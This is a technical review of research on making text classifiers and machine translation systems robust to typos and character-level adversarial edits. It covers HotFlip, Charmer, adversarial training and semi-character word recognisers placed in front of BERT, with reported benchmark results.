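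The figures support the first reason. Michel and Neubig ran the English comments through the Grammarly checker and found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times as many as in a standard set of news articles but still few. Microsoft Word's checker reported 4.6 for French, including proper nouns it did not recognise. In the preprint's tests where 1.6 to 3.3 per cent of words were misspelled, random edits changed the score by −0.1 points in Czech, 0.2 in German and 1.2 in French. The half-point change on Reddit comments is in line with those results. The Reddit test contains too few genuine typos to reveal a benefit, so it does not show that the robustness fails on them.

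Examples from the same kind of text help much more. After one pass over Michel and Neubig's own training comments, their translation models improved from 21.8 to 29.7 BLEU for English to French and from 23.3 to 30.3 for French to English. Some of the improvement came from vocabulary and style. For example, before the extra training, the French output used "tu", the informal word for "you", too rarely.

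BLEU scores on such text also depend on the human translations. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions given to translators for four collections of social media text. All four asked for correct spelling and grammar but differed on whether to keep stretched words, abbreviations and odd capitals. Language models scored better when their prompts matched the instructions for the collection. Nishimwe and colleagues left out the Reddit collection because its documentation gives no details of any such instructions. A translation system could therefore lose points on that collection for writing "to be honest" where the human wrote an abbreviation.

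### Noise modelled on social media

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate the Reddit comments more closely. They further trained a French-to-English model, originally trained on European Parliament proceedings, on 100,000 sentences from the same source with added noise. Each word had a 4 per cent chance of gaining or losing a letter. Less often, the program inserted an emoticon, a swear word or, as a grammatical error, a common function word, and it made matching insertions in the English.

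Their second method generated noise by translation. They trained one model to translate from French to English and another from English to French on TED talks and Reddit comments, tagging each sentence with its source. They then gave the parliamentary sentences the Reddit tag and translated them into English and back into French, which introduced translation errors and made the style more informal.

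| Further training of the parliamentary model | BLEU on Reddit comments | BLEU after adding about 20,000 real Reddit examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 23.74 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.92 | 24.10 |
| Inserted noise | 13.53 | 25.05 |
| Translation there and back, no tags | 18.71 | 24.84 |
| Translation there and back, with tags | 20.49 | 25.75 |

The inserted noise alone lowered the score, even though it resembled the comments. Training on it before the real comments raised the score by 1.3 points over the model without it, but the gain shrank to 0.2 points with only 10,000 real examples. As Karpukhin and colleagues point out, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the spelling errors. The letter edits were combined with swear words, emoticons and extra function words, and any of these could have caused the gain or the loss.

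Vaibhav and colleagues attribute the six-point gain from tagged translation to the quality of the generated noise, since the translator had not yet trained on Reddit comments. But the two models that generated the noise had, so the method indirectly gave the translator information about Reddit vocabulary and style. The gain is therefore weak evidence for robustness to typos. On clean text from news discussions, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the amount of inserted noise, and swear words lowered it most.

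### Large translators without special training

Sperduti and Moreo found that fewer papers studied how to train models for misspellings after large language models arrived, and that few of those papers proposed new methods, probably because experiments on such models are expensive. Translation models still became more robust over the same period.

Peters and Martins compared four kinds of system. The OPUS models are conventional transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained on a single language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation from Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model of undisclosed size. Peters and Martins damaged between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in a text with swaps, dropped letters, doubled letters or keyboard slips. They then fitted a straight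 line to the change in the quality score COMET:

$$\Delta\text{COMET} \approx s \cdot p$$

$p$ is the share of damaged words, and the slope $s$ estimates the change in COMET if every word contained an error. The table gives the slopes for French to English.

| System | COMET on clean text | Swap | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 89.21 | −66.00 | −50.72 | −33.00 | −66.05 |
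| NLLB | 89.25 | −20.75 | −17.10 | −5.36 | −21.80 |
| Tower | 89.63 | −27.64 | −17.93 | −4.39 | −31.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.45 | −5.85 | −5.68 | −1.42 | −8.63 |

OPUS and NLLB are nearly equal on clean French, but OPUS loses three times as much from swaps. The seven other translation directions follow the same pattern, although GPT-3.5 does much worse on Korean input. None of the open models uses a technique designed for robustness to typos. How OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 is unknown.

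Size and the number of languages do not explain the difference. Swaps hurt M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was almost as robust as the larger one. Tokenization does not seem to be a sufficient explanation either. With a keyboard slip in every English word, NLLB's tokenizer produced 2.20 tokens per word and GPT-3.5's produced 2.23, yet in translation from English to French, NLLB's slope was −25 and GPT-3.5's was −8. Misspelled text in the training data is another possible explanation, but Peters and Martins did not measure it.

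The systems were much closer on the Reddit comments, where GPT-3.5 scored 81.3 and OPUS 77.5 for English to French. Those comments have no corrected version, so a gap could come from slang or subject matter as easily as from typos. Peters and Martins therefore added a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, with manual corrections. Between 7 and 9 per cent of the words were non-standard. Each system translated both versions, and a quality-estimation model, which needs no human translation, scored the two results against the corrected original. OPUS scored between 2.8 and 6.5 points lower on the uncorrected posts, depending on the languages, and GPT-3.5 between 0.7 and 1.3 points lower. This is better evidence about real writing than the Reddit test because it compares two versions of the same post, though the corrections may cover more than typos.

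Peters and Martins trained none of these systems on random edits, so it is unclear whether Karpukhin and colleagues' method would improve a large model further. They did test correcting spelling before translation, using a corrector based on mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. When at least half of the English words contained an error, correction raised OPUS's scores for translation into French by more than 40 COMET points. The gains were smaller for NLLB and Tower, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. On clean text, correction lowered scores by at most 0.11 points. On the Reddit comments, it lowered every system's score by at least one point. For Tower, it improved 29 per cent of those translations and made 35 per cent worse.

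## HotFlip: training on character flips chosen by gradient

Adversarial training needs a new search for harmful edits at every step, and testing every possible edit of every training text would take far too long. For models that read text letter by letter, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every single-letter replacement in a text from one calculation, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training.

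### Estimating the effect of a flip

A character-level model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. A flip, HotFlip's term for a substitution, replaces character $a$ with character $b$. If $x$ is the vector for the original text, the altered text is $x + v$, where $v$ has −1 at entry $a$ of the replaced character, +1 at entry $b$ and 0 everywhere else.

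To find the exact loss after a flip, a program must run the network on the altered text (a forward pass). HotFlip uses the gradient instead. A backward pass through the network computes how fast the loss $J$ would rise if any given entry of a one-hot vector grew slightly, including the entries for letters that are not there. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for letter $j$ of word $i$, the estimated rise in loss is

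$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

Only two entries of the gradient matter for each flip, because $v$ is 0 everywhere else. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradient for the whole text, and the program picks the flip with the largest difference between its two entries.

The table works through the word "oil" in a business article. The gradients are invented, and the alphabet has only five letters.

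| Position | a | i | l | o | x | Best flip | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, now "o" | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | o → x | 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 |
| 2, now "i" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | i → x | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| 3, now "l" | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | l → a | 0.4 − (−0.7) = 1.1 |

The program would change "oil" to "oia". The largest gradient in the table, 0.9, is for "x" in the second position, but that flip would add little to the loss because the "i" it replaces also has a high gradient. The best flip replaces a letter that was keeping the loss down with one that raises it.

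The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from the gradient, which describes the effect of slight changes. A flip changes two entries by a full unit, and the loss may curve over that distance. If the loss on the article was 0.2, the estimated loss for the version with "oia" is 1.3, but the true loss could be 0.5 or 3.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. To turn "oil" into "oxil", it flips "i" to "x" in the second position, "l" to "i" in the third, and the blank padding after the word to "l" in the fourth. A deletion shifts the later letters to the left in the same way. HotFlip adds the estimates for the chain's $N$ flips and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector $v$, so that long chains do not score highly merely because they change more entries.

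To make several changes, a greedy search applies the best one, recomputes the gradient on the altered text and repeats. A beam search does the same but keeps the $b$ most promising sequences of changes at each step instead of one. For $r$ changes, it needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every flip would take on the order of $br\,L\,|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is about 14,000 times as many forward passes.

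### Training a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG News, which has 120,000 news articles for training and 7,600 for testing, in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their classifier uses the same kind of character CNN as Belinkov and Bisk's translator, followed by a recurrent network.

A beam search that could change up to 10 per cent of the characters made this classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence on more than 90 per cent of the articles. In a report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "world", with 57 per cent confidence, to "science and technology", with 95 per cent. The search could not turn a word into another word from the vocabulary. Its edits rarely misled people; crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.49 per cent on clean articles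 and 85.71 per cent on altered ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that reading words letter by letter makes a model more vulnerable in one respect, because the vector that a character CNN computes for a misspelling may be close to that of the wrong word. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" gives "owered", whose nearest neighbours included "powered" and "empowered".

For training, HotFlip added altered articles to each batch and used a simpler search. It computed the gradient once, on the clean article, then made the flips with the highest estimated increase in loss all at once, changing 20 per cent of the characters. It left out insertions and deletions because they take much longer to generate. The attack in the final test again used a beam search, also restricted to flips.

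| Training | Error on clean articles | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean articles only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the letter vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With flips chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on flips chosen by gradient lowered the attack's success rate by almost 29 points, compared with only 2.5 for random flips. The method in the third row also uses the gradient, but to shift each letter's vector slightly in a direction that raises the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on word vectors. The shifted vector usually matches no letter, so the model learns to withstand inputs that nobody could type, which may be why training on real flips worked better.

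The lower error on clean articles is weaker evidence, because the difference is about 47 of the 7,600 test articles and chance alone can easily move an 8 per cent error rate by 0.3 points on a test set this size. The result still suggests that training on harmful edits need not make a classifier worse on clean text.

The trained classifier still failed under more than two-thirds of the attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly blame the simplified search used in training, which ignores how flips interact. Suppose the classifier recognises a business article partly by the word "oil". On the clean text, flipping any of the three letters may have a large estimated effect on the loss. After one flip the word is unrecognisable and a second adds little, but the training procedure makes both because it never recomputes the gradient. A beam search recomputes it and makes the second flip in another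 word. The classifier therefore trained on altered articles that were less harmful than those in the test.

Using the beam search in training would have taken a lot of computation. Twenty flips with a beam of ten take about 200 forward and 200 backward passes per article, while the simplified search takes one of each. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that in image recognition, too, the strongest attacks are too slow for training but can break models trained on weaker attacks.

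The experiment also doesn't show how the model handles other kinds of error, because both the training and the test used only flips. Training on random substitutions alone did not help Karpukhin and colleagues' translator with German misspellings, so resistance to flips is a poor predictor of how a model handles ordinary typing errors.

### One edit per word in translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, extended HotFlip to translation and added swaps. They used the same TED talks and the same kind of character CNN as Belinkov and Bisk. As a reason to study the worst errors, they cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system confused two words that differed by a single character and translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The mistranslation led to a wrongful arrest.

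HotFlip's training procedure picks the edit in each word with the highest estimated increase in loss and makes all these edits at once. Finding the edits takes one forward and one backward pass per sentence, and training took three times as long as usual.

To check the estimates, they flipped one letter in every word of the German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits, but the test supports this only indirectly, because it compares whole sentences and an attack needs to rank the possible edits within one sentence. The estimated and true rises are also both sums over the words of a sentence, so they tend to be larger in long sentences, which could produce some correlation even if the individual estimates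 were poor.

The gradient helps an attacker more for some goals than for others. When the attack edits every word and only has to lower the BLEU score, random edits do nearly as much damage as edits chosen by gradient. Flips chosen by gradient cut the French score to 4.27 and random flips cut it to 6.98, while the scores for chosen and random insertions differed by only a tenth of a point. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen by gradient. The gradient matters more when the attacker wants to remove one particular word from the translation and leave the rest intact. Successful attacks of this kind on the French translator took an average of 1.9 character edits with the gradient and 7.7 without it.

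The training experiment compared several models, two of which were trained on text with one flip, insertion, deletion or swap in every word, chosen either at random or by gradient. The table gives BLEU scores for French, which can be compared with each other but not with Belinkov and Bisk's.

| Trained on | Clean | Misspellings | Keyboard | Full scrambling | Random edits | Edits chosen by gradient |
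|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Edits chosen by gradient | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Misspellings, keyboard slips and full scrambling | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Edits chosen by gradient, misspellings and full scrambling | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

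Training on edits chosen by gradient raised the score on misspellings by 4.5 points and lowered the score on clean text by 0.4 points. The German score on misspellings rose as much, from 17.24 to 21.72, with no loss on clean text. The Czech score on misspellings rose from 13.55 to 15.57, but the score on clean text fell by 0.9 points. Robustness to keyboard slips improved greatly, presumably because they are a kind of flip. Fully scrambled words remained almost untranslatable.

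Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how often each kind of edit occurs in Belinkov and Bisk's misspelling lists and used the same proportions in training. They did not add the listed misspellings themselves to the training text, but the proportions reflected information about the test errors that a developer facing an unknown source of typos would not have. The random-edit model used the same information, so this does not distort the comparison between the two methods.

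A difference in training text may distort the comparison between the gradient-trained and random-edit models. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the gradient-trained model needed clean sentences alongside the edited ones to score well on clean text, but they do not say whether the random-edit model also saw any. The random-edit model probably saw few or none, because they describe its training as similar to that of Belinkov and Bisk, who replaced the clean text with a damaged copy, and because it scored three points below the untreated model on clean French.

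Clean sentences in training could also help on the misspelling test, which leaves many words intact. In the three languages, the gradient-trained model led the random-edit model by 2.7 to 3.5 points on clean text but by only 1.4 to 2.1 points on misspellings. The lead on misspellings may come from the clean sentences rather than the choice of edits. On keyboard slips, which damage every word, the lead was 1.8 to 2.7 points. This is better evidence that choosing edits by gradient helps, although the clean sentences may have produced a better translator overall.

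The last column of the table shows a much larger gap, 31.94 against 13.60, but the two models were probably not tested in the same way. The attack on the gradient-trained model started from clean text. For models trained on other noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues first added that noise to the test text, so the random-edit model apparently had to translate words with two edits instead of one. The direction of the gap is plausible, since HotFlip's training produced the same pattern in news classification, but its size is uncertain.

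Karpukhin and colleagues' results on human misspellings give another reason to doubt that the gradient is necessary. The gradient-trained models recovered 24 per cent of the lost BLEU in French, 31 per cent in German and 16 per cent in Czech. Karpukhin and colleagues' random edits, at the highest noise level, recovered 28, 50 and 21 per cent. These figures show that random edits can achieve comparable gains when the model sees many correctly spelled words and new errors on every pass. They do not show that random edits are better, because the two studies used different networks and different amounts of misspelling.

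The model in the last row of the table was trained on a mix of edits chosen by gradient, misspellings and scrambled words. It scored 37.81 on clean French, while a model trained on misspellings alone scored 26.35. The mixed model's training and test misspellings came from the same lists, so its score of 30.27 on misspellings is weak evidence of how well it handles unlisted ones.

### Why subword models need another method

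HotFlip's formula works because changing a letter changes one vector in the model's input. In a subword model, changing a letter can change the number of vectors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give an example in which BERT's tokenizer keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into three, so every later token moves two places. A vector of the form HotFlip uses can't describe this change. The model has a gradient for each token but none for the letters inside it, and gradients can't pass through tokenization.

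The formula also applies to replacing whole tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used it on the language models GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. At each chosen position they shortlisted the 50 tokens with the highest estimates, ran the model on each and kept the most harmful. These replacements disrupted the models' predictions more than random tokens in the same places. But they are seldom typos, because the new token is often an unrelated word, which may change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues had this problem when they applied HotFlip to a word-level classifier of film reviews. After they required each replacement to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly.

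Liu and colleagues made token replacements look like typos. Their program picks the words with the largest gradients and splits each into at least three pieces. It keeps the first and last pieces and replaces the middle ones. To choose replacements by gradient, it temporarily feeds the model a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights to make a wrong answer more likely. The objective also favours pieces that look like the original and have the same length. In one news article, this changed "economy" to "econ0my", and BERT's classification of the article changed from business to science and technology.

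BERT's tokenizer may split an altered word differently from the split assumed in the search. This happened with 31.2 per cent of the altered words but caused only 3 per cent of the attacks to fail. The attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1 to 3.2 per cent, with an average edit distance of 17.3 per article. After BERT was trained on both original and altered texts, its accuracy under the same kind of attack was 60.3 per cent, and the average edit distance rose to 31.2.

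Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) take a simpler approach in *Small Data, Big Noise*. They list possible character edits of a training text, use gradients to select the edited version expected to do the most harm, and train on it. They designed this for fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a language model, and report that it makes models substantially more robust to character errors, particularly when there is little training data.

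Cohen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using gradients. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a small random step barely changes the loss. This explains why adding random noise to a model's vectors has little effect. Random typos are not small steps, so the argument does not apply to them. One random edit in every word cut the untreated French translator's score from 37.54 to 6.85.

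### Charmer: searching without gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the obstacle by not using gradients. Their black-box attack, Charmer, works with any tokenizer. It first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters of a text, which gives $2L+1$ positions for a text of $L$ characters. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, and emptying a filled one deletes a character. The search for a single edit has two stages:

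1. Charmer puts a space in each position in turn, or removes the space if there is one already, and records the loss. It keeps the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
2. It tries every character of the alphabet in those 20 positions, as well as deletion, and makes the edit with the highest loss.

It repeats both stages until the model gives a wrong answer or no permitted edits remain. The film-review sentences in the tests average 214 positions. With a 70-character alphabet, the two stages would take about 1,600 forward passes per edit, compared with about 15,000 for trying every character at every position. If HotFlip could be used, it would need one forward and one backward pass.

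Charmer also has a version that uses gradients after the first stage. It treats the candidate texts as a weighted mixture, adjusts the weights by gradient and chooses the text with the largest weight. On AG News this version fooled BERT 86.94 per cent of the time with 7.33 edits on average, against 98.51 per cent and 3.68 edits for ordinary Charmer. A gradient over mixtures of texts therefore seems a less reliable way to choose a text than running the model on each candidate. The gradient version saved little time on AG News, though it was much faster on some other tasks.

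Abad Rocamora and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned BERT for one pass through a collection of film-review sentences, using one Charmer edit per sentence and an objective that includes a consistency loss. For comparison, they trained other models with TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. They tested the models against a character attack limited to one edit and a word-level attack that replaced words with similar ones.

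| Training | Clean accuracy | Success rate of the character attack | Success rate of the word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Charmer training cut the success rate of character attacks by more than two-thirds. If the success rate counts only sentences that the model classifies correctly without an attack, accuracy under attack rose from about 33 to 69 per cent. The training did not protect against word replacements, and training on token replacements did not help with character edits.

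Errors on clean sentences rose from 7.6 to 12.8 per cent, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as minimal. Some of that increase may come from a difference in training. The standard model has exactly the same accuracy as the ready-made BERT classifier that they attacked elsewhere in the paper, so it probably did not go through the same single pass of training as the other two. The test also used the attack from training and allowed only one edit, so it does not show how the trained model copes with several edits, which fooled the standard model every time.

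Charmer is slow for training because the number of forward passes grows with the length of the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a faster search for CLIP, a pair of models that represent images and captions as comparable vectors. The search tests a space in 50 random positions of a sentence, picks the most damaging position, and then tests 50 random characters there. Training keeps the vector of the edited sentence close to the vector that the original model gave the clean sentence, so it needs no labels.

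In a trial on a small version of CLIP, this search took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 sentences, while Charmer took 118 seconds. Under a one-edit Charmer attack, accuracy on AG News was 59.8 per cent after training with this search and 60.2 per cent after training with Charmer. Training with a weaker search therefore does not always leave a model as vulnerable as HotFlip's classifier was. The difference may arise because the search had only one edit to choose, so ignoring how edits interact could not cause errors.

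The same study compares random and chosen edits more cleanly than the translation experiment does. When the search tests only one position and one character, its edit is random, and everything else about the training stays the same. On a larger version of CLIP, training on random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, while training with the full search raised it by 18.7, from 44.5 to about 63 per cent. The full search lowered clean accuracy on AG News by 0.7 points. The model had trained on single edits, but it also did better than models without this training against attacks with two to five edits.

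## A spelling-recognition model in front of BERT

A separate model can also repair misspelled words before the classifier reads them. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) compared this approach with training the classifier on errors. They fine-tuned BERT, a subword language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT classified 90.3 per cent of clean reviews correctly, but only 45.8 per cent when an attacker could make one edit in each review. Training on random or adversarial edits changed the second figure by less than five points, whereas a word recogniser in front of BERT raised it to 75.0 per cent. The recogniser had also learned from random errors, so the experiment partly compares using synthetic errors to train the classifier with using them to train a separate model.

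### First letter, last letter, unordered middle

The recogniser is a semi-character network, which Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. They based the design on research into how people read scrambled words. In an eye-tracking study they cite, readers' eyes rested on a word for an average of 236 milliseconds in normal text, 244 when the middle letters were out of order and 259 when the first letters were.

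The network represents each word by three vectors joined end to end:

$$x = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ i \\ e \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $b$ marks the first letter, $e$ marks the last, and $i$ counts the letters in between, ignoring their order. For "doctor", $b$ is "d", $e$ is "r", and $i$ contains two "o"s, one "c" and one "t". The typo "docotr" has the same vector, but "doctro" has a different one because it ends in "o". A recurrent network reads the sentence's vectors in sequence and picks the most probable word for each from a fixed vocabulary, so neighbouring words can influence the choice.

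The middle part resembles Belinkov and Bisk's averaged letters. Keeping the first and last letters separate gives "being" and "begin" different vectors, but "form" and "from" still share one. Apart from wrong capitals, most of the errors Sakaguchi and colleagues found were confusions of this kind.

The network learned from newspaper text in which the inner letters of words had been damaged, with the original words as the right answers. It restored 98.96 per cent of words with scrambled middles, 96.70 per cent of those with an extra letter and 85.74 per cent of those with a missing letter. Deletions are harder because they discard information, so "mss" could come from "mess", "mass" or "miss".

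These figures cover only words in the network's vocabulary, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. A network that could output only a few words might score 100 per cent on such a test. They therefore added three fallbacks for words that the network labels as unknown:

- pass the word on unchanged, with any misspelling still in it
- use the output of a second network, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words
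- replace the word with a neutral one such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews

The main network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and was trained on 8,544 reviews. In a test with an error in every eligible word, it got 10.2 per cent of words wrong when it left unknown words unchanged, and 6.9 per cent when the second network handled them. The second network alone got 8.7 per cent wrong, so the small specialised vocabulary is useful for common words.

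### BERT under one and two edits

The attacker could swap, delete or insert a letter, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change a word's first or last letter, common function words, or words of fewer than four letters. For one edit, the attack tried every permitted change until the classifier gave a wrong answer, so the result is the robust accuracy under these rules. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack ran against the whole system, including any corrector.

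| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ready-made spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

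With two edits, BERT did worse after either kind of training than with no defence. Even After the Deadline, the ready-made open-source checker, did far better. The neutral fallback gave the best protection but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points.

The attack scores for the four correctors are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews and a margin of error of about six points either way. The gap between correction and training is much larger than that, but the gap between the last two rows is not.

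The recogniser protects best against swaps. With the neutral fallback, accuracy stayed at 88.3 per cent after one or two swaps, because swapping inner letters doesn't change the recogniser's input. Insertions harmed undefended BERT the most, cutting its accuracy to 46.2 per cent, and the neutral fallback raised this to 78.0 per cent.

In a check of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, the sentiment was still clear to people in 48, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

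### Why training on errors did so little

Pruthi and colleagues report that the trained classifiers had low error on their training examples but did not generalise to attacks on new words. They add that the recogniser receives a more direct training signal, because it is given the right answer for every damaged word, while the classifier is given only a positive or negative label for the whole review.

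The first explanation is plausible because the training data contained so little noise. Random augmentation added one copy of each review with a single edit, so at most 8,544 words were damaged, while the reviews contain more than 16,000 different words. At least close to half of the vocabulary therefore never appeared with an error. A word that did appear misspelled usually had very few of its possible errors. For example, "beautiful" has about 200 misspellings with one extra inner letter.

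Adversarial training added reviews with edits that fooled the current classifier to the training set, and repeated this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on separate reviews. This raised accuracy by only 3.8 to 5.8 points against each type of edit alone, and most of that gain disappeared when the attacker could choose among all four types.

Low training error alone doesn't show that unfamiliar words caused the failure. The paper doesn't compare attacks on words that had appeared misspelled in training with attacks on words that had not, which would test this directly. The recogniser also trained on an error in every eligible word, so it saw many more errors per review than the classifier did. Pruthi and colleagues did not try training BERT on reviews with many errors that changed on every pass, the method Karpukhin and colleagues had used to make translation models more robust.

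Their result is therefore better evidence about sparse noise and a small training set than about training on errors in general. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the Charmer attack to train BERT on film-review sentences, its accuracy under one edit roughly doubled, to about 69 per cent. They used a different attack and probably a larger version of the review collection, so this doesn't show which defence is better. They also found that recognisers of this kind protect a classifier only while the attacker follows the restrictions used in 2019, such as leaving first and last letters unchanged.

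### Sensitivity

The recogniser with the second network corrected the most words, but it was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity that they call sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can produce for the classifier. Let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be the permitted damaged versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ the recogniser, and $V$ the step that turns its output into the classifier's input. Then

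$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct results. To estimate it, they picked one word at random in each sentence and applied every permitted edit to it.

An attacker who can delete one inner letter of "dreadful" can produce six misspellings. Suppose the main network recognises three of them and labels the other three as unknown.

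| Misspelling | Passed on | Second network | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadful | deadful | dutiful | a |
| dradful | dreadful | dreadful | dreadful |
| dredful | dreadful | dreadful | dreadful |
| dreaful | dreaful | dreadful | a |
| dreadul | dreadful | dreadful | dreadful |
| dreadfl | dreadfl | doubtful | a |
| Distinct outputs | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |

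The second network restores one more misspelling than the neutral fallback, but it also lets the attacker turn "dreadful" into "dutiful", which could make the review look positive. With the neutral fallback, the attacker can only remove the word, and the rest of the review may still be enough to classify it correctly. Because the attacker needs only one harmful output, a corrector that makes fewer mistakes can still be easier to exploit if those mistakes are more varied.

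The measured values for BERT follow this pattern:

| Fallback | Words wrong | Sensitivity | Accuracy under one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Second network | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

Sensitivity also helps explain why BERT was more vulnerable than a simple word-level classifier, which kept 58.6 per cent accuracy under one edit even though its accuracy on clean text was only 79.2 per cent. A word-level model maps most misspellings of "beautiful" to the same unknown-word symbol, whereas BERT splits them into different tokens, so the attacker has many more distinct inputs to try.

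Sensitivity is an incomplete measure, however, because it counts outputs without considering the harm they do. A recogniser that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity and would be useless. The results also include an exception: a classifier that combined word and letter vectors had 61.5 per cent accuracy under one edit when unknown words were passed on, but 59.4 per cent with the second network, even though the second network had fewer errors and lower sensitivity.

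Neutral words can also reduce BERT's accuracy on clean text, as happened in a second task, where BERT had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the recogniser on sentences from that task and tested 200 pairs.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| Ready-made spell-checker | 89.9% | 75.8% | 61.6% |
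| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The neutral fallback lost five points on clean text because it replaced some correctly spelled names, and two sentences that differ only in a name are usually not paraphrases. Leaving unknown words unchanged did better on clean text and at least as well against one edit. The best fallback therefore depends on how much the task relies on rare words.

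### More accurate correctors

In *NeuSpell*, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) tested whether a stronger corrector would protect classifiers better. They added vectors from ELMo, a language model that represents words in context, to the semi-character network and repeated the 2019 attack on the three simpler classifiers. The baseline was the original recogniser, set to pass unknown words on. Adding ELMo raised accuracy under one edit from 63.2 to 64.0 per cent for the word-level classifier and from 61.5 to 64.0 for the combined one, but left the letter-level one almost unchanged (51.6 to 51.5). The original recogniser's neutral fallback, which replaced unknown words with "a", had given the letter-level classifier 55.2 per cent, so it helped that classifier more than ELMo did. The test did not include BERT or a classifier trained on noise.

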